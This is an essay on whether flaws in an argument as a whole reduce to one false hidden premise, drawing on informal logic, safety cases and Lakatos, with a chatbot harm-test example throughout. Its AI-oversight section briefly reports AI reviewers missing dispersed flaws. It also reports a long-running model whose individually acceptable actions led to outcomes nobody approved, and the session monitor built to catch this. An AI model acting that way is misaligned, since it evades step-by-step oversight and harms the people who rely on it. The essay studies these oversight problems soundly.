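# Do Global Flaws in an Argument Reduce to a Single False Premise?

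## What is the difference between a local error and a global structural flaw?

A local error is a flaw that someone can show by quoting one step or statement of a text, such as a misplaced decimal point in a bridge design or an inference that does not follow. A global structural flaw lies in the framing of the whole, or in the choice of problem, while each written step passes inspection. An example is a correctly calculated design for a bridge where nobody needs to cross. Both terms apply to anything that one person writes and another examines, including plans, proofs, scientific papers and computer programs. The *artifact* is the thing under review, as written, and the *reviewer* is the person or model that examines it for flaws.

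Some argue that global structural flaws are only local errors that nobody has written down yet. The usual reply is that writing them down is the hard part. Both sides borrow some terms from logic.

An argument offers some statements, its *premises*, in support of another, its conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as *valid* if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true. For example, it is valid to argue that if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. But the argument is unsound, because its premises are false, and so it gives no reason to believe its conclusion. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so a reviewer who finds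 a flaw has removed a reason to believe the conclusion but has not refuted it.

A *hidden assumption* is a claim the argument needs but does not state. Some logicians think "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" relies on the unstated premise that all bachelors are unmarried. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier distinguishes missing premises, which fill a gap between the stated premises and the conclusion, from the many other things an argument takes for granted. The dispute over global flaws is mostly about missing premises.

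### The 1,000-prompt example

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot is safe to release. The team writes 1,000 prompts and has graders mark each of the model's answers as harmful or harmless. The first run gives 80 harmful answers. The team then trains the model until a run on the same prompts gives 5. In a short report, the team writes that the harm rate on the test has fallen from 8 percent to 0.5 percent, and that company policy treats a model as safe to release if fewer than 2 percent of its answers in use are harmful. The team concludes that the model is safe to release.

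In one version of the story, the report contains a local error. Its table for the final run lists 14 harmful answers about weapons, 12 about self-harm, 15 about fraud and 9 about harassment, but the line underneath gives the total as 5 instead of 50. A reviewer can refute the argument by quoting that line and adding up the four numbers, because the correct total means a harm rate of 5 percent, which is over the limit even on the team's own test.

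In the other version every count is right. However, the prompts are all short, single questions in English. The people who will use the model hold long conversations in a dozen languages, paste in documents, and rephrase a request when the model refuses it. Their conversations might draw harmful answers 6 percent of the time. The team also adjusted the model until it did well on these prompts, so even if they were a fair sample of real use at the start, the final score may not reflect how the model handles other prompts. The only false sentence in the report is its last one, "the model is safe to release," and quoting it doesn't explain what went wrong.

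### The reduction and the search reply

The *reduction* is the thesis that any global structural flaw becomes a local error once someone writes down the argument's hidden assumption. Here the assumption is that *the harm rate on the test is close to the harm rate in use*, where "close" means within one percentage point. With this premise added, a test rate of 0.5 percent implies a rate in use of at most 1.5 percent, which is under the 2 percent limit. The argument is now valid, so it can fail only if a premise is false. In the second version of the story the new premise is false, so the flaw that seemed to belong to the whole report is now a local error that a reviewer can quote, like the miscounted total. The same repair works for any argument, because a logician can always add the associated conditional as a premise, which is the statement "if these premises are true, then this conclusion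 is true".

The reduction is appealing partly because it explains how a text can be wrong even though nothing in it is wrong, by saying that the faulty part is missing from the page. It also has practical appeal, because if the thesis held in a useful sense, a reviewer who could only test statements one at a time could deal with every flaw, given a complete enough list of statements.

Defenders of the *search reply* can grant nearly all of this. They can agree that the sentence exists, that adding it makes the argument valid, and that it is false. But they deny that this makes the reviewer's job any easier, because the reviewer receives the report without the sentence. Rereading each line more carefully does not help, since each line is correct. The reviewer has to come up with a claim about the world outside the text, and there are many candidates: that the graders agree on what counts as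 harmful, that the released model is the same build as the tested one, that users will not learn to get around refusals, that harm per answer is a better measure than harm per user. Most of these may be true. Govier observes that there are indefinitely many ways to expand an argument so that it becomes valid, so the reviewer has no finite list to work through. Anyone who picks out the sentence about test and use has already understood what is wrong with the report, and the reduction does not explain how they discovered it.

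Planners have long treated this search as a separate task. RAND's description of the book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders did not anticipate or had "forgotten" they were making, and the book offers techniques for finding them. This claim rests on practitioners' experience, but a recent measurement points the same way. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three AI reviewers with access to the full code repository covered between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of the valid concerns that people had raised about instruction files, the documents that tell coding agents how to work on a project. The reviewers did best, at 6 to 7 percent, on outdated content, which they could compare with explicit signals. They missed most concerns that rested on developers' unwritten background knowledge. The study leaves open whether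 this is a lasting limit or a gap in training.

A defender of the reduction can answer that "Does the test resemble real use?" is now a stock question, so a reviewer who has seen one bad benchmark will quickly ask it of the next and easily notice the hidden assumption. This answer is fair, but it makes how hard a flaw is to find depend on what the reviewer already knows, which is close to the search reply's claim.

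### Finding, locating and checking

Some of the disagreement comes from using the word "local" for three separate tasks. *Finding* is noticing that something is wrong, *locating* is identifying the statement at fault, and *checking* is confirming that this statement is false. The three feel like one task when they happen quickly, as they do with the miscounted total. The reviewer notices that the figure looks too small beside the table, points to the line, and redoes the addition to confirm the error, all in less than a minute.

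An experienced reviewer may sense that the second version is flawed without locating the flaw, only because 0.5 percent seems too good for a chatbot. A reviewer can also notice a defect and still reach the wrong verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one AI reviewer accepted 28 wrong software patches, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews.

Once the assumption is written down, the reviewer can easily find it in the sentence about test and use. Checking it requires a measurement of harm in real use, which the reviewer does not have. A random sample of 600 answers from real conversations would be enough to estimate a harm rate near the limit to within about one percentage point, and a few graders could read that many in a week. But before release there are no real conversations to sample. The team can run a pilot with volunteers, but it would then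 have to assume that the volunteers resemble the public, which is the same kind of assumption on a smaller scale. Use also changes after release, as new groups of people arrive and existing users learn what the model will do. Confirming the premise may therefore take months of usage data. Refuting it can be much faster, because at a true harm rate of 6 percent, the 600 answers would contain about 36 harmful ones, compared with the 3 expected from the test rate.

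OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real counterpart. The company had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and limited internal use revealed failures that its existing pre-release tests had not captured. It paused access, built new tests from those failures, and later restored limited access under closer monitoring. OpenAI now holds that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. This does not contradict the team's premise, which requires only that two rates be close, and usage data is needed to determine how close they are.

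So the written assumption helps with locating. Someone must still have found the flaw beforehand, and someone must check the premise afterwards.

### Dispersed errors and AI oversight

These distinctions matter for AI oversight because developers use models to review the work of other models, and some of these reviewers work by pointing at passages. An early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2024 to support reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers they prefer. As the answers improve, the remaining mistakes become subtler and the raters miss more of them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors then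 ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example.

The procedure favours flaws that can be located in one place. A contractor who inserts a bug knows where it is, and CriticGPT's critiques consist of quotations from the answer with a comment attached to each. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), writing, "Our work focuses on errors that can be pointed out in one place", and left errors spread across many parts of an answer for the future. McAleese and colleagues added that such bugs "may not be simple to localize or explain" and that they had not investigated them.

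A dispersed error is still different from a global structural flaw. If one function in a program returns a length in metres and another reads it as feet, each function could work correctly when paired with a different one. But both parts of the mistake are in the program, so a reviewer can find it by comparing the two functions. The report on the 1,000 prompts contains no such pair of conflicting parts to compare.

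Since 2024, work has mostly focused on giving the reviewer more context. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's later code reviewer and say that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and not suitable for deployment. Reviewers that see only the changed lines often miss how a change interacts with the rest of the program, so Trębacz and colleagues gave a model access to the whole repository and let it run code. The model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. They also warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

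More text alone does not have this effect. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, sorted 350 proposed code changes by where the evidence of a problem lies: in the changed lines, elsewhere in the same file, or in other files that depend on it. Given the changes and a short summary, eight models detected 15 to 31 percent of the issues that human reviewers had flagged. All eight did worse when Kumar added surrounding material, mainly on problems whose evidence lay elsewhere in the same file, where the additions should have helped most. Kumar's models received a fixed package of at most about 2,500 tokens (fragments of words), whereas OpenAI's reviewer could open files and test whether a suspected problem was real. This contrast fits the search reply, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

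Scattered faults are also hard by other measures. Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, scored models separately for naming every faulty line of a program and for naming some of them, and found that the models often named some but not all. *BenchChecker* (2026), which tested older models on repairing bugs, reports that 49 of the 61 cases they solved involved changes to a single file. *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025) used models to judge 100 COBOL programs with deliberate faults. The models struggled when a fault depended on distant parts of the program. They were also worse at working out what was missing than at recognising what was there, which is the weakness that matters for hidden assumptions.

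The best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) catch about one-third of known defects overall. The benchmark labels defects by root cause, impact and severity, so this figure does not show how much worse the systems do on dispersed defects.

OpenAI has met this problem in the behaviour of models as well as in their code. In an internal trial of its long-running model, it saw sequences of actions in which each step could look acceptable on its own but the outcome was one nobody would have approved. Its earlier controls judged single actions, so the company added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. People had already found the failures in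 that set, so the replay measured how well the safeguards recognise a known kind of flaw.

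## Can any bad argument be rewritten as a valid one with a false premise?

Any argument with a false conclusion can be rewritten as a valid argument with a false premise by adding one premise. If the original premises are P1 to Pn and the conclusion is C, the added premise is the associated conditional, "if P1 and P2 and so on up to Pn, then C". C then follows by *modus ponens*, the rule that "B" can be inferred from "A" and "if A, then B". Because the new argument is valid and C is false, at least one of the original premises or the conditional must be false.

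The deduction theorem of formal logic states that if a set of assumptions together with A proves B, then those assumptions alone prove "if A, then B". Modus ponens gives the converse. So when an argument has no assumptions besides its own premises, its conclusion follows exactly when the new premise, the associated conditional, is a truth of logic, which needs no support from facts about the world. If the conclusion does not follow, the conditional is an ordinary claim that could be false. Adding it to the premises replaces the question of whether the conclusion follows with the factual question of whether the conditional is true.

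For the report on the 1,000 prompts, the associated conditional is "if the test rate is 0.5 percent and the limit in use is 2 percent, then the model is safe to release". Logicians usually count a conditional as false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. In the version with the miscounted total, the real test rate is 5 percent, so the "if" part is false and the conditional counts as true. The error is still in the line with the wrong total. In the version with unrepresentative prompts, both stated premises are true and the model is unsafe, so the conditional is false.

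The procedure is less reliable when a bad argument happens to reach a true conclusion. Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, considers an argument from "two plus two equals four" to "Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer Mongolia". Both statements are true, so the conditional that connects them also counts as true, and adding it as a premise makes the argument valid with only true premises. The argument is still worthless, because we can show that the conditional is true only by showing that the conclusion is true.

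The same could happen to the safety report. If the model's harm rate in use happened to be 1 percent, the model would be safe to release, and neither the associated conditional nor the assumption that test and use are close would be false. But the team would have no better evidence than before, and the report would still be at fault because it relied on a premise that nobody had grounds to believe. The reduction should therefore be amended to the claim that anyone can rewrite a bad argument as a valid one with a premise that is either false or without independent support.

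### Why the added premise explains so little

The procedure is the same for every argument, so a reviewer learns nothing about a particular argument by carrying it out. Govier points out that the associated conditional is exactly as hard to assess as the original inference, so a critic who can assess one doesn't need the other. Levi (1995) similarly objects, in *The Case of the Missing Premise*, that adding "the conclusion follows from the premises" as a further premise doesn't help someone who doubts it.

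In practice, critics usually target a more general claim than the associated conditional. *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (2010) explains the difference with two terms and an example from the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst. They call the associated conditional the *logical minimum* and contrast it with the *pragmatic optimum*, a more informative claim that the speaker is plausibly relying on. Their example is "Angie is nosy, since she is a real woman." The logical minimum is "if Angie is a real woman, then Angie is nosy", which a listener who has never met Angie can say little about. The pragmatic optimum is "real women are nosy", which the listener can dispute by naming a woman who is not.

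Hitchcock finds the general claim by taking an expression that occurs more than once in the associated conditional and replacing it with "any" or "every". In "Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal", the repeated expression is "Socrates", and the result is "every man is mortal". To defend this method, he considers the argument that the drug Depo-Provera is safe because it is an effective contraceptive. When he wrote, people accepted the premise and disputed the conclusion. If the drug is in fact safe, the associated conditional is true, and a critic who looks only at the conditional has nothing to object to. Yet the argument is plainly bad, and the critic can show this by mentioning the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that was effective but not safe. This reply is only relevant if the argument depends on the general claim that any effective contraceptive is safe.

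For the safety report, the recipe gives the premise "any model with a harm rate of 0.5 percent on these 1,000 prompts is safe to release under a 2 percent limit". A reviewer could refute this without measuring the new model, by finding one earlier model that scored as well on the same prompts but gave harmful answers 4 percent of the time in use. The premise would still be false even if the new model happened to be safe.

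But the recipe does not identify why the argument fails. The phrase "these 1,000 prompts" occurs only once in the argument, so the recipe leaves it unchanged, and the general claim doesn't mention short questions, English, or a team that adjusted its model to the test. To write "the harm rate on the test is close to the harm rate in use", a reviewer has to think about how the prompts compare with real conversations, which can't be done by rearranging the report's own words. Mathematicians do something similar when they look for what Imre Lakatos called a hidden lemma, an unstated step of a proof that a counterexample reveals.

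The informative assumption is also a stronger claim than the associated conditional. Suppose the harm rate in use is 1.8 percent. That is 1.3 percentage points above the test rate, so the assumption that the two rates are within one point is false. But the model is under the limit, so the conditional is true. A critic who refutes the assumption here has shown that the team's reasoning was unreliable, though the team could answer that it never needed the rates to be so close.

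Govier thinks that adding informative premises to an argument generally risks attributing to the arguer claims they don't hold. Her example comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin, who asked in 1970 whether it would be shocking to sterilise a woman after her twentieth child. If not, he suggested reducing the number until it was low enough to control population. To connect the two ideas, a critic could add the premise that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a less extreme but socially significant one. This premise is easy to attack, and easier than Hardin's own inference, but Hardin may never have believed it, so refuting it may not refute anything he was committed to.

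Hitchcock tries to limit this problem by generalising only as far as context and plausibility allow. One of his examples is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. He generalises over both substances, so a critic can reply that the same reasoning would have justified legalising heroin in the nineteenth century, when opium was legal. He does not extend the claim from substances to activities such as driving without a seat belt, because that would be unfair to the speaker. These choices require judgement, so the recipe is less mechanical than it first appears.

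Some assumptions may not generalise at all. *The paradoxical associated conditional of enthymemes* (Plumer, 2000) describes a region where the government sells cheap water to many farmers, while others buy their water elsewhere and still make a profit. Someone concludes that every farmer in the region could manage without the cheap water. That depends on local prices and on how similar the farms are, so a counterexample from another region would be irrelevant. The safety team could likewise reply that its claim was only about this model and this test. The reviewer would then have to examine the test itself instead of relying on what had happened to other models.

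The logical minimum helps distinguish objections. In an example from *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?*, Tony says that Max can fly because bats can fly, and Bob replies that Max's wings are torn. If the only unstated premise is "bats can fly", Bob wrongly appears to be denying it. The paper instead keeps "if Max is a bat, then he can fly" as the premise and treats "bats can fly" as the reason for believing it. Bob can then accept the general rule and deny that it covers Max. In the same way, a reviewer could accept that test rates are usually close to rates in use, but deny that this holds for a test on which the team has trained its model. Either exception can be raised as an objection to the conditional, but only by someone who already knows about the torn wings or the training.

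### Should critics treat every argument as deductive?

*Reconstructive deductivism* is the view that a critic should read every argument as an attempt at a valid one and supply whatever premises it needs to be valid. In *On Deductivism*, Simard Smith (2007) distinguishes this view from normative versions of deductivism, which set a standard for good inferences without claiming that every argument is an attempt to meet it. The reduction doesn't depend on reconstructive deductivism, because it only requires that someone can write down the missing premise. But if reconstructive deductivism is right, the false premise was already part of the argument, and its falsity counts against the argument as its author meant it.

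The view is attractive partly because it simplifies criticism. The textbook author Stephen Thomas, whom Govier discusses, observes that once a critic has filled in all the premises, the inferences are certain and only the truth of the premises is left to examine. Hitchcock adds another reason to prefer this kind of criticism in many cases. Suppose someone argues that Samantha is trustworthy because she has red hair. A critic could dismiss the premise as irrelevant, but Hitchcock would rather say that the argument rests on a false assumption. He thinks "irrelevant" is a slippery word that lets critics present a disagreement about facts as a point of logic.

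Govier objects that on this view nobody ever reasons badly, because rewriting makes every inference valid and the only possible mistake is a false premise. No argument would then count as a fallacy, or as an ordinary inductive argument, which aims to make its conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

The loss of inductive arguments matters for the safety report because it reasons from a sample to a larger whole. Suppose a more careful team draws its 1,000 prompts at random from real use and does not train on them. The sample can still mislead by chance. A model with a harm rate of exactly 2 percent, which is too high for the policy, would give five or fewer harmful answers in about one such test in 15,000. The deductive version of the report would then contain a false premise, that the rate on the test is close to the rate in use, even though the team reasoned well and had bad luck. By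 inductive standards, a critic can distinguish this team from the original one, whose sample was unrepresentative. If the critic looks only for false premises, both reports contain the same one, and the critic has to ask separately whether each team had good grounds to believe it.

Govier's point that there are indefinitely many ways to make an argument valid is also a problem for Thomas, who holds that an argument is unsound only if every set of premises that would make it valid contains a falsehood. No critic could check every set, so Thomas limits this requirement to "reasonable" attempts to make the argument valid. Govier also tried filling in two short inferences about the history of common sense without using the associated conditional, and after five additions she was still unsure that the reasoning was valid. Simard Smith thinks Leo Groarke, a leading deductivist, has a version of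 the view that can answer Govier's criticisms, but raises other objections to each way of justifying it.

Levi thinks the problem arises earlier, when a critic restates someone's words as a list of premises and a conclusion. He went back to Hardin's editorial and found that the passage about the twentieth child was not the main argument. Hardin had argued that voluntary measures would not control population and that forced sterilisation was preferable to the other forms of compulsion. He expected this to shock readers and used the thought experiment to weaken their resistance. In Levi's view, Govier's restatement looks fallacious because it leaves out what Hardin was responding to.

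If a global flaw lies in how an author frames a problem, a critic who restates the argument without that framing may end up looking for a false premise in a different argument.

Another of Levi's examples closely resembles the 1,000 prompts. A nurse named Martha wrote to an advice column to oppose a plan to let a three-year-old boy watch his mother give birth. She had assisted at 5,000 births or more, and in her experience fathers in the delivery room were a nuisance who might faint. Levi points out that Martha takes for granted that this birth will happen in a setting like the ones where she worked, where nobody would welcome the boy, and has not considered that the family may have planned something different. Levi denies that this assumption is a premise of her argument, because she has never thought about it.

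A defender of the reduction can accept this. Levi agrees that Martha's reasoning depends on the assumption and that the assumption is unwarranted, which is all the reduction requires. Hitchcock also doubts that such assumptions are missing premises. He once concluded that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road, and he was not aware of having left anything out. He prefers to treat the assumption as a rule that licenses the step from premise to conclusion. If the assumption was never in the author's mind, a reviewer cannot recover it by asking what the author was thinking, and has to work it out from what the argument requires.

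Shecaira (2018), in *The Value of Methodological Deductivism in Argument Construction*, defends a more limited form of deductivism. He advises people who put forward arguments to try to make them valid, with plausible premises, but he does not claim that all arguments are secretly deductive. He begins with an example from Groarke, "Jones is a politician, so he is not to be trusted", to which Groarke adds the unexpressed premise "No politicians can be trusted." Shecaira doubts that many reasonable speakers would accept that premise. In his own version, a friend's repeated questions gradually lead the speaker to something closer to "around election time, we cannot trust politicians on issues tied to their party's agenda". The speaker probably had no precise generalisation in mind at the start.

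Shecaira expects his advice to prevent people from remaining unconvinced without being able to say why, and from agreeing only because a doubtful claim stayed hidden. He does not predict that people will agree more often. He also insists on premises without qualifiers that let speakers dismiss counterexamples. Someone who says that politicians are "generally" dishonest can dismiss any number of honest ones as exceptions, but having to make the argument valid would force them to state the exceptions in advance.

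Shecaira exempts people with statistical training who can measure the strength of their arguments. The safety team might claim this exemption, since it can calculate how precisely 1,000 prompts measure the rate for prompts of that kind. But the calculation doesn't cover the step from those prompts to real conversations, so his advice is still useful there. Following it also means that the team does the search itself, and the team knows most about how it wrote the prompts. Shecaira leaves open whether his advice works better than an established alternative, having authors go through a list of critical questions for their type of argument. He says empirical research could help settle this.

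### Why some rules have to stay unwritten

A critic who tries to write down every assumption in an argument will never finish, as Lewis Carroll showed in his dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (*Mind*, 1895). Achilles presents a geometric argument with two premises. Statement A is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and statement B is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet that Z follows, so it asks Achilles to add a statement C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. This is the argument's associated conditional. The Tortoise accepts C, but the argument now depends on the claim that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, so the Tortoise asks Achilles to add that too. Each addition creates a longer argument with a new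 associated conditional, so Achilles never reaches Z.

Govier concludes that people have to use some principles of inference without stating them as premises, or they could never infer anything. She proposes never counting the associated conditional as a missing premise. Plumer agrees, and argues that logicians have been forming the conditional incorrectly by leaving out the hidden premise. If an argument has stated premises P, a hidden premise I and a conclusion C, the conditional that represents the whole argument is "if P and I, then C", not "if P, then C".

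For the safety report, Plumer's version is "if the test rate is 0.5 percent, the limit is 2 percent, and the rate in use is within one point of the test rate, then the model is safe to release under the policy". This is true by simple arithmetic, so the only doubtful part of the argument is I, the claim that the rate in use is within one point of the test rate.

The reduction still works despite the regress, because a defender needs to add only one premise and modus ponens is reliable whether or not anyone writes it down. But the regress limits what a reviewer can achieve by checking statements one at a time. Even with a complete list of true premises, the reviewer must still see that the conclusion follows from them, and adding another premise cannot replace that step.

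The reduction can also hide a bad pattern of reasoning. Hitchcock describes a person who infers that Charles works with graphite because he has black stains on his hands, as people who work with graphite do. The pattern is bad because many other things leave black stains. Adding the associated conditional turns the mistake into a claim about Charles, which is true if he happens to work with graphite. Applying Hitchcock's recipe as widely as possible exposes the bad pattern, but applying it more narrowly can produce a somewhat plausible claim, such as one about graphite and stained hands. Hitchcock admits that he does not know how to resolve this.

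### Safety cases with no gaps

Engineers have a practical version of the same dispute. An *assurance case*, or *safety case* when it concerns safety, is an argument that uses evidence to justify a claim about a system, such as that an aircraft is safe to fly. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), the computer scientist John Rushby divides a case into two kinds of step. Evidential steps go from tests and measurements to modest claims, and reasoning steps combine those claims into larger ones. In his slides *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby says that testing supports the claim that a system is "adequately tested", not that it is "fault free".

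Rushby wants every reasoning step in an assurance case to be deductive, so that the smaller claims together imply the larger one. If they only "strongly suggest" it, they leave a gap containing a *defeater*, a doubt or objection that could overturn the conclusion, and nobody knows how large such a gap is. If every step is deductive, all remaining doubt lies in the evidence at the bottom of the argument. His standard in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* comes from the theory of knowledge and requires assessors to have dealt with every doubt so thoroughly that they cannot imagine new information that would change their minds.

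If the safety team followed this rule, it could not conclude "safe to release" directly from a test rate of 0.5 percent. It would also need a claim about real use, and evidence for that claim. This is the best practical argument for the reduction, because authors who must close every gap have a reason to look for what is missing.

A team can make its argument valid without looking for cases its test missed. It could write "if the model passes this test, then it is safe", and every reasoning step would be deductive. The standard of evidence prevents this. Under Assurance 2.0, a later framework that Rushby helped to develop, evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. The team would see a low harm rate on short English questions if the model were safe in long conversations, but it might well see the same rate if the model were not, so the test gives little support to the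 conditional. But a reviewer must already have thought of long conversations to apply the standard in this way.

Rewriting an argument as a valid one moves the doubt onto its premises but does not reduce it. If a valid argument has ten independent premises, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent. The conclusion could still be true if a premise were false, but the argument would no longer support it. Assurance 2.0 treats an argument's logical soundness as its main positive measure of confidence and assesses the remaining doubts separately.

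Other engineers question the value of making these arguments more formal. Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, acknowledges that engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets a formal specification, but argues that it is unclear whether formalising a safety argument improves it, or whether any benefit is worth the cost. Only people who read formal logic can examine a case in logical notation, so it also has fewer potential critics. That would be a serious loss if the hardest part is thinking of the objection, since a nurse or a pilot may know something a logician doesn't about how people use a system.

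This worry applies less to Rushby's demand for deductive steps, because a team can write those steps in ordinary language. The assumption about test and use, for example, is one plain sentence. Graydon's question about benefits still applies, because a team could put effort into building a deductive structure that doesn't help anyone find the important gap.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) extends this approach to AI by applying Assurance 2.0 to the most capable models. Under this method, a claim affected by a defeater counts as unsupported until the team resolves the defeater, and so does every claim above it, up to the claim that the system is safe. Any probabilities the team had attached to those claims become meaningless, although probabilities elsewhere in the argument may still be valid. The order in which the team takes up defeaters can greatly change how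 much work the assessment needs. If the team confirms a defeater, it may have to modify the system or take it offline. The team and its reviewers are responsible for identifying the defeaters.

Two reviewers of the report on the 1,000 prompts could each raise a correct defeater that removes the support for the claim that the model is safe to release. One writes, "The prompts do not resemble real use." The other writes, "A low score on this test does not show that the model is safe," which only denies the associated conditional. Only the first objection gives the team a reason to collect longer conversations in more languages. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, but identifying that premise may be no more informative than the second reviewer's objection.

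## How did mathematicians trace false theorems to hidden lemmas?

Mathematicians have sometimes learned that a theorem was false before anyone could say which step of its proof had failed, much as a reviewer might know that a safety report's conclusion is wrong but find no fault in any line. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how they resolved such cases, and his account is the fullest version in mathematics of the reduction of a global flaw to a single false premise. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) presents it as a dialogue between a teacher and his pupils about one formula, with the real history in the footnotes.

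### Euler's formula and three kinds of counterexample

The formula is about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. If a polyhedron has V vertices (corners), E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed the pattern in 1750. The teacher in the dialogue offers a three-step proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811.

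First, we imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber, cut out one face, and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. Only one face is gone, so the formula holds for the solid if V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. Second, we draw diagonals across the faces until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. Third, we remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one vertex, and the total stays the same in both cases. At the end a single triangle remains, for which 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

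Each step of a proof depends on a lemma, a smaller claim that supports the theorem. Lakatos calls a counterexample *local* if it refutes a lemma and *global* if it refutes the theorem, and it can be both. A text with a global structural flaw is like a proof with a counterexample that is global but not local. In both, the conclusion is false even though no written step is refuted.

The cube provides only a local counterexample, one that refutes a lemma but not the formula. A pupil removes a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube. This removes a face but no edges or vertices, so the third lemma is false. The teacher repairs the lemma by restricting it to *boundary* triangles. The pupil then removes boundary triangles in an order in which the eighth of the ten takes two edges and no vertex with it, which changes the total and leaves the network in two pieces. The teacher's next version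 says that there is an order for removing the triangles that keeps the total fixed until the last one. Another pupil complains that the teacher has not explained how to find such an order or shown that one exists. The first two versions were false, although they looked obviously true. The third may be true, but it assumes most of what the step was meant to establish.

A picture frame is a counterexample of both kinds. A square frame with a diagonal joint at each corner has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, four each on the front, back, outside and inside. The formula fails because 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The first lemma also fails, because the hole keeps the frame from being stretched flat after one face is cut out. A reviewer can therefore explain the false conclusion by quoting the first step.

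The cylinder is harder to deal with. It has three faces (the top, the bottom and the curved jacket), two circular edges and no vertices, so the total is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. It satisfies every definition of a polyhedron that the class has considered so far. If someone cuts out the jacket, the two remaining discs lie flat, as the first lemma requires. The cylinder cannot violate the second lemma, that each new diagonal adds a face, because diagonals join vertices and it has none. It cannot violate the third lemma, which is about removing triangles, because it has no triangles. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) identifies the missing assumption, which is that the flattened network is in one piece. Someone who cuts out the top instead gets a network that is in one piece, and has to explain the failure another way.

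*Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics* (Currie, 1979) gives a rule for counterexamples that refute a theorem but none of the stated lemmas. In such cases, the stated lemmas do not establish the theorem, so there must be a hidden lemma that the counterexample also refutes. The mathematician should find this lemma, write it into the proof and add it to the theorem as a condition. The cylinder is then no longer a counterexample, because the theorem does not cover cylinders.

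This is the reduction applied to proofs. Currie even includes the associated conditional, the claim that the premises imply the conclusion, among the conjectures that can go wrong in any informal proof. The conditional is easier to refute here than in the safety report because it is a claim about all polyhedra. The cylinder satisfies every stated lemma but not the formula, so it alone refutes the conditional.

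The rule guarantees that a lemma is missing, but it does not identify the lemma. Lakatos jokes about a short cut, in which a pupil tired of new definitions suggests defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. This definition removes every possible counterexample and leaves nothing to investigate. The mathematician Richard Baltzer seriously suggested much the same thing in 1860. His statement was correct but did not help anyone understand the failure, and the same is true of the reviewer's comment that says only that a low test score does not show that the model is safe.

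The rule also doesn't specify when to stop listing lemmas. Bağçe and Başkent point out that a complete list would have to include lemmas such as "all triangles have three edges", and that it is unclear where the list would end. In practice, the conditions people add to a theorem are the lemmas for which they already have counterexamples. A theorem with many conditions is therefore partly a record of the objections people have thought of so far.

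Each new condition also makes the theorem cover fewer solids. Mathematicians can instead look for a more general formula, V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of tunnels through the solid. For the picture frame, g is 1, so the formula correctly gives 0. Currie observes that the choice between these repairs depends on what the mathematician wanted to know. Someone who wanted to know which solids give a total of 2 should add the condition, but someone who wanted a relation that covers every polyhedron can use the picture frame to look for one.

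A variant of the picture frame shows why testing the conclusion is not enough. Without the diagonal joints, the front and back are each a single ring-shaped face, and the total becomes 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The formula now holds, but two steps of the proof fail. The hole still prevents anyone from stretching the frame flat. Also, a line from the outer edge of a ring to its inner edge does not cut the ring in two, so it adds an edge without adding a face, and this failure cancels out the first. A safety report can likewise be right by luck if the prompts are too easy but the graders are too strict.

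### Where the counterexamples came from

The history in the footnotes supports the search reply more than the rule does. In 1812–13, soon after Cauchy's proof, Simon Lhuilier published a counterexample to Euler's formula: a cube inside another cube, without touching it, for which V − E + F equals 4 instead of 2. According to Lakatos, Lhuilier got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, in which some translucent crystals had an opaque crystal inside them. Johann Hessel made the same discovery twenty years later from cubes of lead sulphide enclosed in calcium fluoride. Neither found the counterexample by rereading Cauchy's steps more carefully.

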